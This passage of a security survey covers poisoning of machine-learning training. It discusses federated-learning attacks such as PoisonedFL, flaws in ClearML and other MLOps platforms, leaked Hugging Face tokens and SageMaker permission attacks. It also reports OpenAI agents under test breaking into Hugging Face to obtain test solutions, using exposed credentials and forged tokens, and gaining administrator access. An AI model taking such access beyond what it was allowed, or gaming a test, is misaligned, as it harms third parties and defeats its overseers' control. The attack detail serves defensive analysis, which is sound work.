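Later researchers also attacked general accuracy, and got past the simple defences. In *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), the attacker enrols fake phones instead of breaking into real ones, and uses them to push the model towards a bad model chosen in advance. This significantly reduced accuracy even with norm clipping, which limits the size of updates. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places fake devices at the easy end of a range of attacks, because the attacker needs very little knowledge or access.

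*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) explains why many earlier attacks failed against defences. The forged updates often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so they partly cancelled each other. In one test of Cao and Gong's attack, the updates reversed direction for more than 35% of the parameters from each round to the next.

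In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. In every round, the fake devices send updates in those directions. The attacker estimates the size of honest updates from how the model changed in the previous round and makes the fake ones a similar size. The attacker also checks whether the model has moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds. If it hasn't, a defence is probably removing the updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses. In the one-parameter example, the attacker would send small updates within the limit until they add up to 0.5.

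Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, including norm-bounding, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The attack raised the error rate by about 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations it reduced the model's accuracy to close to random guessing or worse. A detector built to spot the attack's repeated direction also failed once the attacker reversed a small random share of the parameters in each round.

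This is the strongest reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues. In their default setup, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake devices to 1,200 real ones, so a sixth of all participants were fake. That is more than 1,600 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for forged updates. Both results can be right, because simple defences that work against an attacker with a tiny share of the devices fail once the attacker can enrol enough fakes.

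Later work gives some support to each side. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that proposed defences and found that about 40% had tested them only against simplistic attacks. About 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison. Many published defences are therefore probably weaker than they look.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that attack papers also exaggerate. They re-ran known attacks on image, text and tabular data with random device selection, slow or disconnected devices and no scaling of updates. Several attacks that had looked reliable stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance, and results varied far more between datasets. If the server randomly picks 10 of 100 devices each round, an attacker must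 control 71 of the 100 to have at least four picked 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues advise attackers against scaling up their model updates because it can harm the normal task, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such harm. Chen and colleagues also assume a more powerful realistic attacker than Shejwalkar does. They simulated only 100 devices and let the attacker control 1–10% of them.

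### The cost of many devices

The disagreement over defences is therefore largely about how many devices one attacker can enrol as Sybil accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems already keep Sybil accounts out. Xie and colleagues assumed that an attacker could create them on a laptop with an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

If the server accepts emulated phones, each extra device costs almost nothing. If it accepts only real ones, the attacker has to buy them, and Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that each would cost about $25. For an app with a billion users, controlling 0.01% of devices would cost $2.5 million, and matching the ratio in the PoisonedFL tests, one fake device for every five real ones, would cost $5 billion. For an app with 10,000 users, the attacker could match that ratio with 2,000 phones for $50,000. These figures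 exclude the work of rooting the phones, keeping them running and avoiding detection. Renting a botnet, a network of devices that someone has already hacked, might be cheaper, but its operator could probably earn more by using it for bank fraud.

Device attestation is the main way to keep emulators out. The phone's hardware or operating system produces a signed statement that the phone is genuine and its software unmodified, and the server checks the signature before accepting an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite Android's SafetyNet as an example. If attestation works, it forces the attacker to use real phones and makes forged updates much harder to send from them. An owner can still type false sentences into a genuine phone, so the attacker keeps the weaker of the two permissions. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that data poisoning takes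 more resources in large systems, because its success depends on how many participants the attacker controls.

The server can also look for Sybil accounts by their behaviour. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that devices run by one person will act alike. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested it on a medical prediction model scored by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the Sybil accounts all sent the same update, FoolsGold ignored them and the model kept its score of about 0.89, even with Sybil accounts making up 60% of participants. When the attacker adapted, FoolsGold penalised the honest participants instead. Another defence, which relied on the median size of the submitted updates, failed once there were 15 Sybil accounts,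 because the median update then came from a Sybil account.

The same study proposes checking each participant's identity before enrolment. This check suits a group of hospitals better than a keyboard app, since hospitals can prove who they are and few people would show identification to get better word suggestions. It can't stop a genuine member from misbehaving, which the study tests separately by having the largest participants train on reversed labels.

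Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates impractical in such groups because members sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. Their argument concerns how likely the attack is, and they did not test it. An attacker who took over one hospital's system in a group of ten would control 10% of the participants and take part in every round.

### What secure aggregation hides

All the defences that examine or limit individual updates conflict with protecting privacy. An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the total. In one common design, every pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks meaningless alone, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds up all the updates.

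The server then can't detect that one update is 100 times larger than the others, or identify which account sent it. It also can't simply apply norm-bounding, a median or FoolsGold, since each requires information about individual updates. Each device could be programmed to limit its own update, but an attacker who controls a device would bypass the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that building anomaly detection into the cryptography securely and efficiently was a difficult open problem. Attestation still helps because it checks the device without inspecting the update.

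Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms for federated learning. Only four offer secure aggregation, though three of the others offer different cryptographic tools that may also hide updates. All nine offer plain averaging, usually weighted by how much data each device has. Only two list a robust aggregation rule, but most of the other seven support differential privacy, which may still limit update sizes. Weighting by data size could itself be a weakness, because a server that can't see the data presumably has to trust each device's report of how much it holds.

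### Federated tuning of language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models that classify images or predict a word. Researchers have also studied federated instruction tuning, in which several participants train a large language model to follow instructions without sharing their examples. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that existing defences often behave unpredictably on updates from these models and have difficulty detecting subtle malicious behaviour.

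The gap between the two permissions may also be narrower there. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model refuse requests about chosen topics or groups of people. The share of malicious participants ranged from 1% to 20%. In one example with 10% of participants malicious, the model refused fewer than 10% of the targeted requests whether the attackers changed their data or forged their updates, and forging worked only slightly better. Refusals rose as the attackers' share grew, but at 20% the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, which could alert the developer.

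An attacker might not need to enrol. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers organisations that tune a model together and have all unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Existing defences failed in this case. Many of them look for participants who differ from the majority, which doesn't help if every participant has some poisoned examples. An outsider could presumably cause this without an account on the training system by planting text on websites that several of the organisations use.

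## ClearML: a low-level account on a shared machine-learning platform

The owner of an enrolled phone can send updates to a model but can't open anyone else's data. A data scientist with an account on a shared machine-learning platform can open datasets and stored models directly, but usually only their own team's. An attacker with such an account may therefore want to reach other teams' work. *Machine Learning Operations* (2024), by the AI-security company HiddenLayer, describes six flaws in one such platform, ClearML, and how an attacker could combine several of them to gain that access. HiddenLayer reported the flaws to ClearML's developers before publishing them in February 2024, and worked with the developers to fix them.

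### What the platform holds

A ClearML server is a central store for a team's machine-learning work. Members of a project upload datasets, record experiments (runs that test how well a model works) and save the resulting models. They can also put an experiment in a queue, and an agent (a program on a worker machine) runs it. Members can test or improve each other's models, and the platform keeps a record of each version. The queue lets them share powerful computers.

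This arrangement makes an ordinary member's account unusually useful to an attacker, because one data scientist on a shared platform may have permission to change stored data, run training jobs and publish models within a project. Many organisations give these permissions to different people.

Users access ClearML through a website or through a Python package on their own computers. Both send requests to an API server, which carries out tasks such as creating projects and inviting members. A separate file server stores models and other saved files, called artifacts, and a database stores login details.

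### The six flaws by access needed

The flaws were in different parts of the system and required different levels of access. The CVE numbers in the table are standard public identifiers for software flaws.

| Access the attacker needed | Flaw | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No login | CVE-2024-24592, in the file server | Reading, changing or deleting stored files |
| No login, but a logged-in user had to open the attacker's web page | CVE-2024-24593, in the API server | Acting as that user |
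| An account that could add artifacts to a project | CVE-2024-24590, in the Python package | Running code on the computer of anyone who loaded the artifact |
| An account that could add or change a dataset | CVE-2024-24591, in the Python package | Writing files to the computer of anyone who used the dataset |
| An account that could add sample images to a project | CVE-2024-24594, in the website | Running a script in the browser of anyone who viewed the samples |
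| Access to the server machine | CVE-2024-24595, in the open-source version's database | Reading users' login details, stored as plain text |

Three of the six vulnerabilities suit an attacker with an ordinary account. CVE-2024-24590 comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which data scientists often use for models. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so anyone who opens a colleague's saved model is trusting that colleague not to have put harmful instructions in it.

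All three flaws affect only people who open something the attacker has uploaded, so an attacker whose account could reach only their own projects would have no victims.

### Joining another team's workspace

The open file server offered no easy way around this limit, even though anyone could overwrite files there. Each artifact's location included a long unique identifier for its task, and attackers could see identifiers only for tasks their own account could view, which excluded those in other teams' workspaces.

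HiddenLayer therefore used CVE-2024-24593, a cross-site request forgery vulnerability. When someone is logged in to a website, their browser may attach the login cookie to any request it sends there, even if a page on a different site triggered the request. ClearML had no protection against this. If a member of the target team opened a web page the attacker had prepared, the member's browser would send ClearML a request to invite the attacker's account to the team's workspace. The server would treat the request as the member's own and send the invitation.

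The attacker could forge the request without a ClearML login but needed an account to receive the invitation. After joining, they had a member's permissions, and the server would treat any change they made as authorised. This is a form of privilege escalation, even though the attacker gained a member's permissions rather than an administrator's, because nobody had meant to share the work with them.

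From there, the attacker could poison the data by changing a dataset before the team trained on it, or tamper with an artifact by replacing a saved model. Either would be more direct than rating a chatbot's answers. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, such ratings had far less effect than writing to the training set.

HiddenLayer also showed how the attack could spread. A script hidden among a project's sample images would run when other members viewed them, and could get the attacker invited to their workspaces. Only one person would need to open the attacker's web page, and the attack could then reach the others when they looked at results in a workspace they trusted. HiddenLayer then uploaded a malicious artifact that reported who had opened it, on which device and when.

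These flaws could have led to data poisoning, but none was reported. HiddenLayer demonstrated access to a workspace and ran code on a user's computer, but did not poison a dataset or train a model on poisoned data. It mentions poisoning only as a possible result of compromising data scientists' accounts.

Public records contain little evidence of real attacks either. In MITRE's *CVE-2024-24593* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the request-forgery flaw as of June 2025. CISA also listed none for the file-server flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-24592* (2024), but it made that assessment one day after HiddenLayer published the flaw. A team might also never notice an altered dataset, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has altered one.

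### A changed file with the old checksum

The file server did not check logins. Anyone who knew the server's address could upload files, and anyone who also knew a file's location could replace it. After a file was replaced, ClearML's website still showed the old size and checksum (a hash of the file's contents), so a user who looked at the page would see no sign of the change. The website presumably displayed values recorded at upload.

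A checksum protects a file only if someone recalculates it. Version 1.14.3 of ClearML's Python package added a hash check for pickle files, according to a release note in Safety's vulnerability database entry, *Vulnerability ID*. If the package compares each file with a hash saved at upload, the check should catch a file swapped on the server, but not one that was already malicious when it was uploaded.

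The file server accepted changes from anyone, with or without an account. An account could still be useful to an attacker, because it let them see the task identifiers needed to find particular files. An attacker with permission only to view a project could therefore probably have overwritten its models, even though the interface would have treated the account as read-only.

According to ClearML's security guide, versions before 1.16.0 leave the file server unsecured even if the administrator has turned on password login for the website. The file server has checked access tokens since 1.16.0. A reply on ClearML's support forum also confirmed that the open-source version's login scheme did not cover the file server. One participant warned of a "false sense of security", and the thread included a suggestion to mention the gap in the security guide.

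### How many servers were exposed

HiddenLayer looked for ClearML servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and got 179 results. Of the servers it could reach, 19% had no login on their website, so anyone could potentially view or change their datasets and models. HiddenLayer does not give the number of reachable servers, but 19% of all 179 would be 34.

Some of the other servers let anyone register an account. An authenticated external attacker could get into these most easily, but HiddenLayer does not count them. On a server with no login, the attacker is an unauthenticated outsider with a user's powers. Where an administrator issues every account, the attacker has to steal one or persuade someone to grant one.

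The scan probably missed many servers, since a company can keep ClearML on an internal network that Shodan can't reach. Such a network would not have stopped the request forgery, because the forged request comes from the browser of someone already on the network. The scan also dates from early 2024 or before, so the proportions may have changed.

Default settings probably explain some of the open servers. ClearML comes with a "free access" login that its security guide calls inherently insecure. It also has publicly known default keys, which the guide tells administrators to change if outsiders can reach the server. If the keys are unchanged, an attacker can use one to pass the login check without registering or stealing anything, so the check provides almost no protection.

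### Why the raters disagreed about privileges

HiddenLayer and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) each rated the six flaws under CVSS 3.1. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer* (2025) shows that they gave three of them different values for Privileges Required. The table gives the score calculated from each rater's values.

| Flaw | Privileges: HiddenLayer | Privileges: NVD | Score: HiddenLayer | Score: NVD |
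|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-24590, malicious artifact | Low | None | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2024-24591, malicious dataset | Low | None | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2024-24595, plain-text login details | High | Low | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Each pair of ratings matches on the other seven metrics, so the scores differ only because of the privileges rating. For CVE-2024-24590, OSV's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024) lists HiddenLayer's score of 8.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024) lists 8.8, the score that NVD's values produce. Both are in the High band, but for the flaw involving plain-text login details, the difference in the privileges rating raises the severity from Medium to High.

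HiddenLayer probably chose Low for the malicious artifact because an attacker would normally need an account to upload one to a project. The NVD analyst chose None, stating that they had identified no privileges the attacker would need. The flaw's public description mentions a "maliciously uploaded artifact" but not who can upload one, so an analyst relying on it would have found no login requirement. The analyst may also have considered that the faulty code runs on the victim's computer, where the attacker has no account.

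Either value could be right, depending on the server's setup. Low fits a server where an administrator issues the accounts, and None fits one with no login. If anyone can register, the value depends on how an analyst treats self-service accounts. The open file server also supports None in some cases, because an attacker who knew an artifact's location could replace it without logging in.

The raters may also have made different assumptions about the plain-text login details. HiddenLayer describes an attacker who already has access to the server machine, and may have assumed that this meant administrator control. The NVD analyst chose Low because the description did not clearly specify privileges that qualify as High.

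In all three cases, NVD assumed a lower level of required access than HiddenLayer did. This is a cautious choice when a description is incomplete, but it means "None" in a public database may show only that nobody recorded a login requirement. Finding out whether an ordinary account is enough would require checking how the product works.

The raters' scores differed most for the script hidden among sample images, although both rated the required privileges as Low. HiddenLayer scored the flaw 9.9, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2024-24594*, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-24594* (2024) gives 5.4. The NVD analyst thought the exposed information and possible changes did not appear critical, and that the attack needed another user's involvement. That may be fair for the script alone, but HiddenLayer's attack used it to reach more workspaces, where the attacker could change whole projects.

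### Similar flaws in other platforms

Researchers have since found flaws that low-level users could exploit on several similar platforms. As with ClearML, nobody is known to have used these flaws to tamper with a model.

The simplest route to a stored model was in MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments and storing models. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), the server did not check users' permissions for particular files when those files were uploaded in several parts. If the server was set up to handle stored files, one user could overwrite another's artifacts without first joining a workspace. The entry lists "model supply chain poisoning" as a possible result, although this report calls replacing a finished model artifact tampering. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* gives the flaw a score of 9.0, with Low privileges required. MLflow fixed it in version 3.10.0.

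Another MLflow flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), also required Low privileges, but it only let users download models they had no permission to see. An attacker could use it to steal a model but not to corrupt one. Both flaws have the same privileges value, so a defender can't use that value to tell which one threatens what a model learns.

Label Studio, a tool for labelling training data, had a flaw that let one user take over other users' accounts. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22033 Detail*, published in January 2026, a logged-in user could hide a script in their keyboard-shortcut settings. The script could run in other people's browsers and collect their access tokens. With those tokens, an attacker could presumably change labels under several annotators' names and so get around a limit on how much each account can contribute. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1502*, an AI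 tool found and combined the weaknesses, and the attack was then confirmed manually.

On Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs on a cluster of computers, each user or team works in a separate area called a namespace. NVD's *CVE-2026-47237 Detail* (2026) describes how someone with the contributor role in any one namespace could steal other users' tokens, then take over their accounts and data. The role included permission to change how the cluster's shared gateway directed traffic, and everyone's tokens passed through that gateway. On installations that automatically create a namespace for each new user, any valid login was enough to carry out the attack.

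ERNW, the security company that found the Kubeflow flaw, reported it on 7 March 2025, and Kubeflow fixed it the next day. In Insinuator's *CVE-2026-47237*, ERNW says that the flaw dated back to at least September 2019 and that the company did not request a CVE number until March 2026. Administrators who relied on CVE listings to decide what to update would have had no warning for more than a year after the fix.

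A flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift AI gave a low-level user the most power. The platform covers data preparation, training and running finished models (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725*, a data scientist with an ordinary notebook account (a notebook is a web page for writing and running code) could become an administrator of the whole cluster. An attacker who did so could presumably change every team's data, training jobs and stored models on the cluster.

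Red Hat gave this flaw a CVSS score of 9.9 but rated it Important, one level below Critical, because the attacker needs a login. That requirement lowers the CVSS score by only 0.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) describes a flaw in Kubeflow Pipelines that has the same CVSS values except that it needs no login, and its score is 10.0. Red Hat's rating makes sense for a small team of trusted employees, but less so for a university that gives notebook accounts to thousands of students, any of whom might lose a password.

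## Hugging Face: leaked tokens and uploaded datasets

A ClearML server usually holds one organisation's work, whereas Hugging Face is a public hub where anyone can register and publish. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported that it hosted more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets. Many developers train on these datasets or start from these models. An attacker can register and upload a new model or dataset, or steal a publisher's token and change one that people already use.

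### What an account and a token can change

Each model or dataset is stored in a repository, a set of files with a recorded history, under the name of a user or an organisation. A new user can create repositories under their own username and edit anything in them. They can also suggest changes to other people's repositories, but someone with write permission has to accept them.

Programs log in with an access token instead of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds. A read token can download everything its owner can see, including private files. A write token can also change every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner selects, such as a single model.

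A thief with a stolen write token can change an organisation's repositories only if the token owner's role in the organisation allows writing to them. The token may then permit both data poisoning and artifact tampering. The thief could add 250 documents in one upload, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Training scripts often fetch a model or dataset by name, as an example in Hugging Face's documentation does. Unless the script specifies a version, it gets the latest one. A script that fetched a sound dataset on Monday can therefore fetch a poisoned one on Tuesday from the same publisher under the same name. People who chose the dataset because they trusted the publisher have no obvious reason to check it again. The repository's history shows the change, but under the name of the token's owner. If that owner's programs upload files every day, one more upload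 may not stand out.

### Lasso's search for exposed tokens

In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso looked for tokens that people had accidentally published in their code. Tokens follow a fixed pattern, so the team could search for them on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the researchers split the search into many narrower ones. They then checked each token with a Hugging Face service that returns its owner, its permissions and the owner's organisations.

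The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Of these tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission, and 77 could write to an organisation's repositories. The researchers could also change 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

The most serious finding was that leaked tokens gave read and write access to the organisations behind the language models Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience Workshop) and Pythia (EleutherAI). The researchers demonstrated this by creating a new model repository called "test" in Meta's account. They do not report changing any existing model or dataset, so the poisoning risk is inferred from the permissions they found. Lanyado writes that millions of users were vulnerable, but this estimate is based on download counts, which probably include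 many repeat downloads by programs.

Lasso told Hugging Face and the tokens' owners, many of whom, including the four companies above, revoked their tokens and removed them from the public code the same day. The researchers had also found an older type of token, issued to organisations, that Hugging Face had already withdrawn. These tokens no longer gave write access, but a thief could still use them to download private models after making a small change to the login code in Hugging Face's Python library. The change was possible because that code runs on the user's own computer. Hugging Face then blocked downloads with the old tokens too.

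The survey doesn't show whether anyone else found the tokens first. It is also nearly three years old, and the hub's token system has changed since.

### Later leaks and new token controls

People still publish tokens by mistake. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI says that AI agents it was testing found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and used them to create a repository. In July, an agent found another 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself and confirmed that the accounts had write access. The agents were looking for credentials they could use, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether leaks have become more or less common.

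Lasso had urged Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and revoke them. The company now lets anyone who finds a token report it, then cancels the token immediately and emails its owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token was valid, so a thief can't use it to test stolen ones. In its older instructions, Hugging Face only warned users not to leak tokens and reminded them that they could replace one. Even with the new service, a thief may find a token before anyone reports it.

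Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for software in regular use, because a thief can do less with them. In July 2026, it added presets for these tokens. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD and Full Access. A fine-grained token can therefore still grant broad access, as the Full Access preset does. Even a narrow token can be enough for poisoning, since an attacker needs write permission only for the dataset they want to corrupt.

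Hugging Face accepts ordinary read and write tokens by default, but organisations on paid plans can refuse them. These organisations can also require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token. The administrator may catch a token with too many permissions, but approval doesn't stop a thief from using the token later. Administrators' own tokens skip this review, although they would probably do the most damage if stolen. For automated jobs, Hugging Face can issue a short-lived token at the start of each run, so developers don't have to store a lasting one that could leak.

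### Uploading something new or changing something popular

An attacker who registers an account can publish a poisoned dataset immediately but has to get people to use it. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, an unverified first-person post, claims that a deliberately poisoned dataset stayed up for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. The author did not know whether anyone had trained a model on it. Each of the 14 datasets that Lasso could have changed had more than 2,400 downloads in a single month.

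According to the post, Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of a report but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it. If that is right, removing a poisoned dataset from the hub leaves existing copies in use, no matter who uploaded it.

An uploader can get more downloads by imitating a trusted publisher. In May 2026, a malware repository posing as an OpenAI project reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) says the repository was online for about 36 hours and cites HiddenLayer's estimate of 244,000 downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, since attackers can inflate download counts to get onto the list. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* notes that most malicious uploads are ignored or get few downloads before someone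 flags them.

The fake project contained a program that stole login details from victims' computers. This suggests how an attacker could go from uploading a project to stealing tokens. If a victim maintained a popular dataset, the attacker might get a token with permission to change it.

An attacker can sometimes gain access to a company's work just by registering an organisation, without stealing a token. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an organisation under a company's name. The company's employees found it, assumed it was official and joined. As the organisation's owner, the researcher could presumably have changed any models or datasets they uploaded there.

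The two kinds of attack also need different clean-up. Hugging Face can delete a malicious uploader's account without affecting anyone else's work. After a token theft, the publisher has to work out which changes the thief made, because revoking the token doesn't undo them.

### Pinned versions and content hashes

The hub keeps each repository's history in Git, a version-control system that records every set of changes as a commit. Each commit is identified by a hash of the files and the history before them. A team can pin a dataset by writing this hash into its training script. If a thief later changes the dataset, the change gets a new hash, and the script still requests the old version.

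Some teams instead pin to a tag, a readable label such as "v1.0" attached to a commit. This is weaker because someone with write permission can move the tag to a different commit.

| What happens | Latest version by name | Pinned to a tag | Pinned to a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the dataset after the team reviewed it | Team gets the change | Team gets it if the thief moves the tag | Team keeps the reviewed version |
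| The dataset was already poisoned when the team chose it | Team gets the poison | Team gets the poison | Team gets the poison |
| The team moves to a newer version without checking it | Not applicable | Team gets any poison in it | Team gets any poison in it |
| The dataset lists web addresses, and a page behind one changes | Team gets the new page | Team gets the new page | Team gets the new page |

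Pinning therefore works well against a token thief but hardly at all against a patient uploader whose dataset is malicious from the start. It also means that when a publisher removes poisoned rows, teams that pinned the earlier version keep training on them until they update.

A team can also record a hash of each file after reviewing it and compare hashes after every download. This protects against a fault or an intruder making the hub deliver the wrong file for the right commit. The check suits hosted files better than Carlini and colleagues' image lists, because a file on the hub normally changes only when someone edits or replaces it.

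The team has to store its hashes somewhere the attacker can't change them. A hash on the dataset's own page offers little protection, because an attacker with write permission can replace the file and then update the hash to match.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The most serious known attack on Hugging Face's own systems began with an uploaded dataset. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. They uploaded a dataset that exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. This exposed secrets held by a processing worker (a program that reads uploaded datasets) and let the agents run their own commands on the worker.

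The agents took credentials from the worker, including cloud keys, for other internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they used such credentials to move into several of its clusters, or groups of linked servers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* that they gained administrator access to some of these clusters and write access to some of the company's source code. These permissions went far beyond an ordinary user's.

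Hugging Face's disclosure mentions "a malicious dataset" but does not say which account uploaded it. According to OpenAI's report, the agents found the 14 exposed credentials on 10 July and published the first malicious dataset the next day. The report also says they used exposed users' credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to widen their access. They therefore probably used one of these credentials for the upload.

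The agents therefore needed an ordinary account, but probably not a stolen one. Any registered user can publish a dataset, and the agents did not need anyone to trust the publisher or download the dataset, because Hugging Face's own software opened it.

A free account would probably have been enough, so an analyst could rate the CVSS privileges value as None or Low, depending on how they treat self-service accounts.

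Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised all users to replace their tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

### How Hugging Face could rule out tampering

On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face announced that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the hub). It made a stronger statement about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean". The company did not explain in the announcement how it had checked users' models and datasets.

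Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, mostly from logs on an outside server the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. They concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and had affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The agents had also written to datasets they controlled, but used these to pass along commands and stolen data.

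Other evidence supports this conclusion. The agents were trying to get the test's solutions and had no apparent reason to poison anyone's model. Network restrictions also blocked their attempts to reach the hub's main database, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. The agents did reach a separate database belonging to the dataset service. OpenAI says an agent modified one private source code repository and proposed a change, but the proposal was closed without being merged into the company's software.

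But the investigators could examine only the actions they recovered. As Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an attacker may have had write access even if no unauthorised package was released. The agents' use of other people's logins also makes malicious changes harder to spot. According to OpenAI, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private file from a user's account on 12 July. If such a token also allowed writing, the log might have recorded a malicious change as the user's own.

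To confidently rule out tampering, a hub needs a record of every change made during the intrusion, stored where the intruder could not edit it. It also needs hashes of its files from before the intrusion, kept in a separate system. Comparing these with hashes of the current files would reveal changes missing from the logs. The hub would then have to ask owners whether they had made the changes that appeared under their names. Doing this for every repository would take enormous work, but the hub could start with the most downloaded ones. Teams that recorded hashes before July can check the files they use without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

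## Stolen cloud credentials: which permissions are enough

A thief with a Hugging Face write token can change whatever the token's owner can change on that site. It is harder to tell what a thief could change with credentials for a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because each provider sells many services with separate permissions. A company that trains models in the cloud usually runs the training in one service and stores the files in another. An account with read-only access to models in the training service may still be able to overwrite the model files in the storage service.

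Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes several attacks of this kind and the permissions they need. He says X-Force Red, the IBM team he works for, has used them in security tests for clients. All of them need a working login. According to Hawkins, attackers commonly find logins on shared drives, internal wikis and staff computers, or in public code and old data leaks, and they also trick employees into handing them over. One stolen login can expose another, as in a scenario where a data scientist's account gave access to a notebook that contained the password for the company's MLflow server in plain text.

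### Three attacks on Amazon SageMaker

SageMaker is Amazon's service for training and running models. Its registry lists a company's models, but the model files are in S3, Amazon's general storage service. Amazon offers ready-made sets of permissions for both services, and Hawkins identifies the minimum sets needed for each attack.

| Attack | SageMaker permission | S3 permission |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model | Read-only | Read-only |
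| Replace a model | Read-only | Read and write |
| Run code on a notebook's machine through its start-up configuration | Full access | None listed |

The attacker can copy a model by finding it in the registry and downloading its files from S3. They can replace it by uploading a changed file to the same place, and the company gets the attacker's version the next time it deploys the model.

The notebook attack needs control of SageMaker itself. Each notebook runs on a rented machine, and an administrator can choose a script that runs whenever the machine starts. The attacker stops the notebook, attaches a harmful script and restarts the notebook. The script has full control of the machine, where the attacker may find training code, data and passwords for other systems.

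A thief who can write to S3 can replace a model, while one with the same SageMaker role but no S3 write access can only copy it. An administrator who reviewed only SageMaker permissions could not tell the two accounts apart, because both would appear able to view models but not change them.

The minimum permissions Hawkins lists are probably more than an attacker needs, because Amazon's ready-made permission sets are broad. The full-access set for S3 covers all the storage in an account, but replacing a model requires writing to only one location. A company might give a data scientist a much narrower set that still allows writing there. An attacker who already knew where the model file was might not need any access to SageMaker.

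### From replacing a model to poisoning its data

IBM's testers replaced model files to run code. They chose a model saved in pickle, the format behind one of the ClearML flaws, and swapped it for a file with instructions that would give them control of the server that loaded it. Hawkins calls this model poisoning, but it is artifact tampering. In his example, the new file doesn't have to work as a model, and he does not describe altering a dataset or training a model on altered data.

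The same S3 permission would allow data poisoning if it covered the training data. S3 stores both datasets and models as files, so an account that can overwrite one can overwrite the other unless the company has separated them. The attacker could add false examples or change labels without touching SageMaker.

But poisoning the data would take more knowledge than replacing a model. The attacker can find the model's files through the registry, but the registry may not show which dataset the next training run will use. The attacker would probably have to find that in the training code, along with the format of the data and any filters. A change made after the last training run also has no effect until the company trains again.

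Volume is less of an obstacle, because someone with write access could add Souly and colleagues' 250 documents in minutes. Read access to storage would also let the attacker download the newly trained model and test whether the poison had worked. A Wikipedia editor could run that test only if the developer published the model or let people query it.

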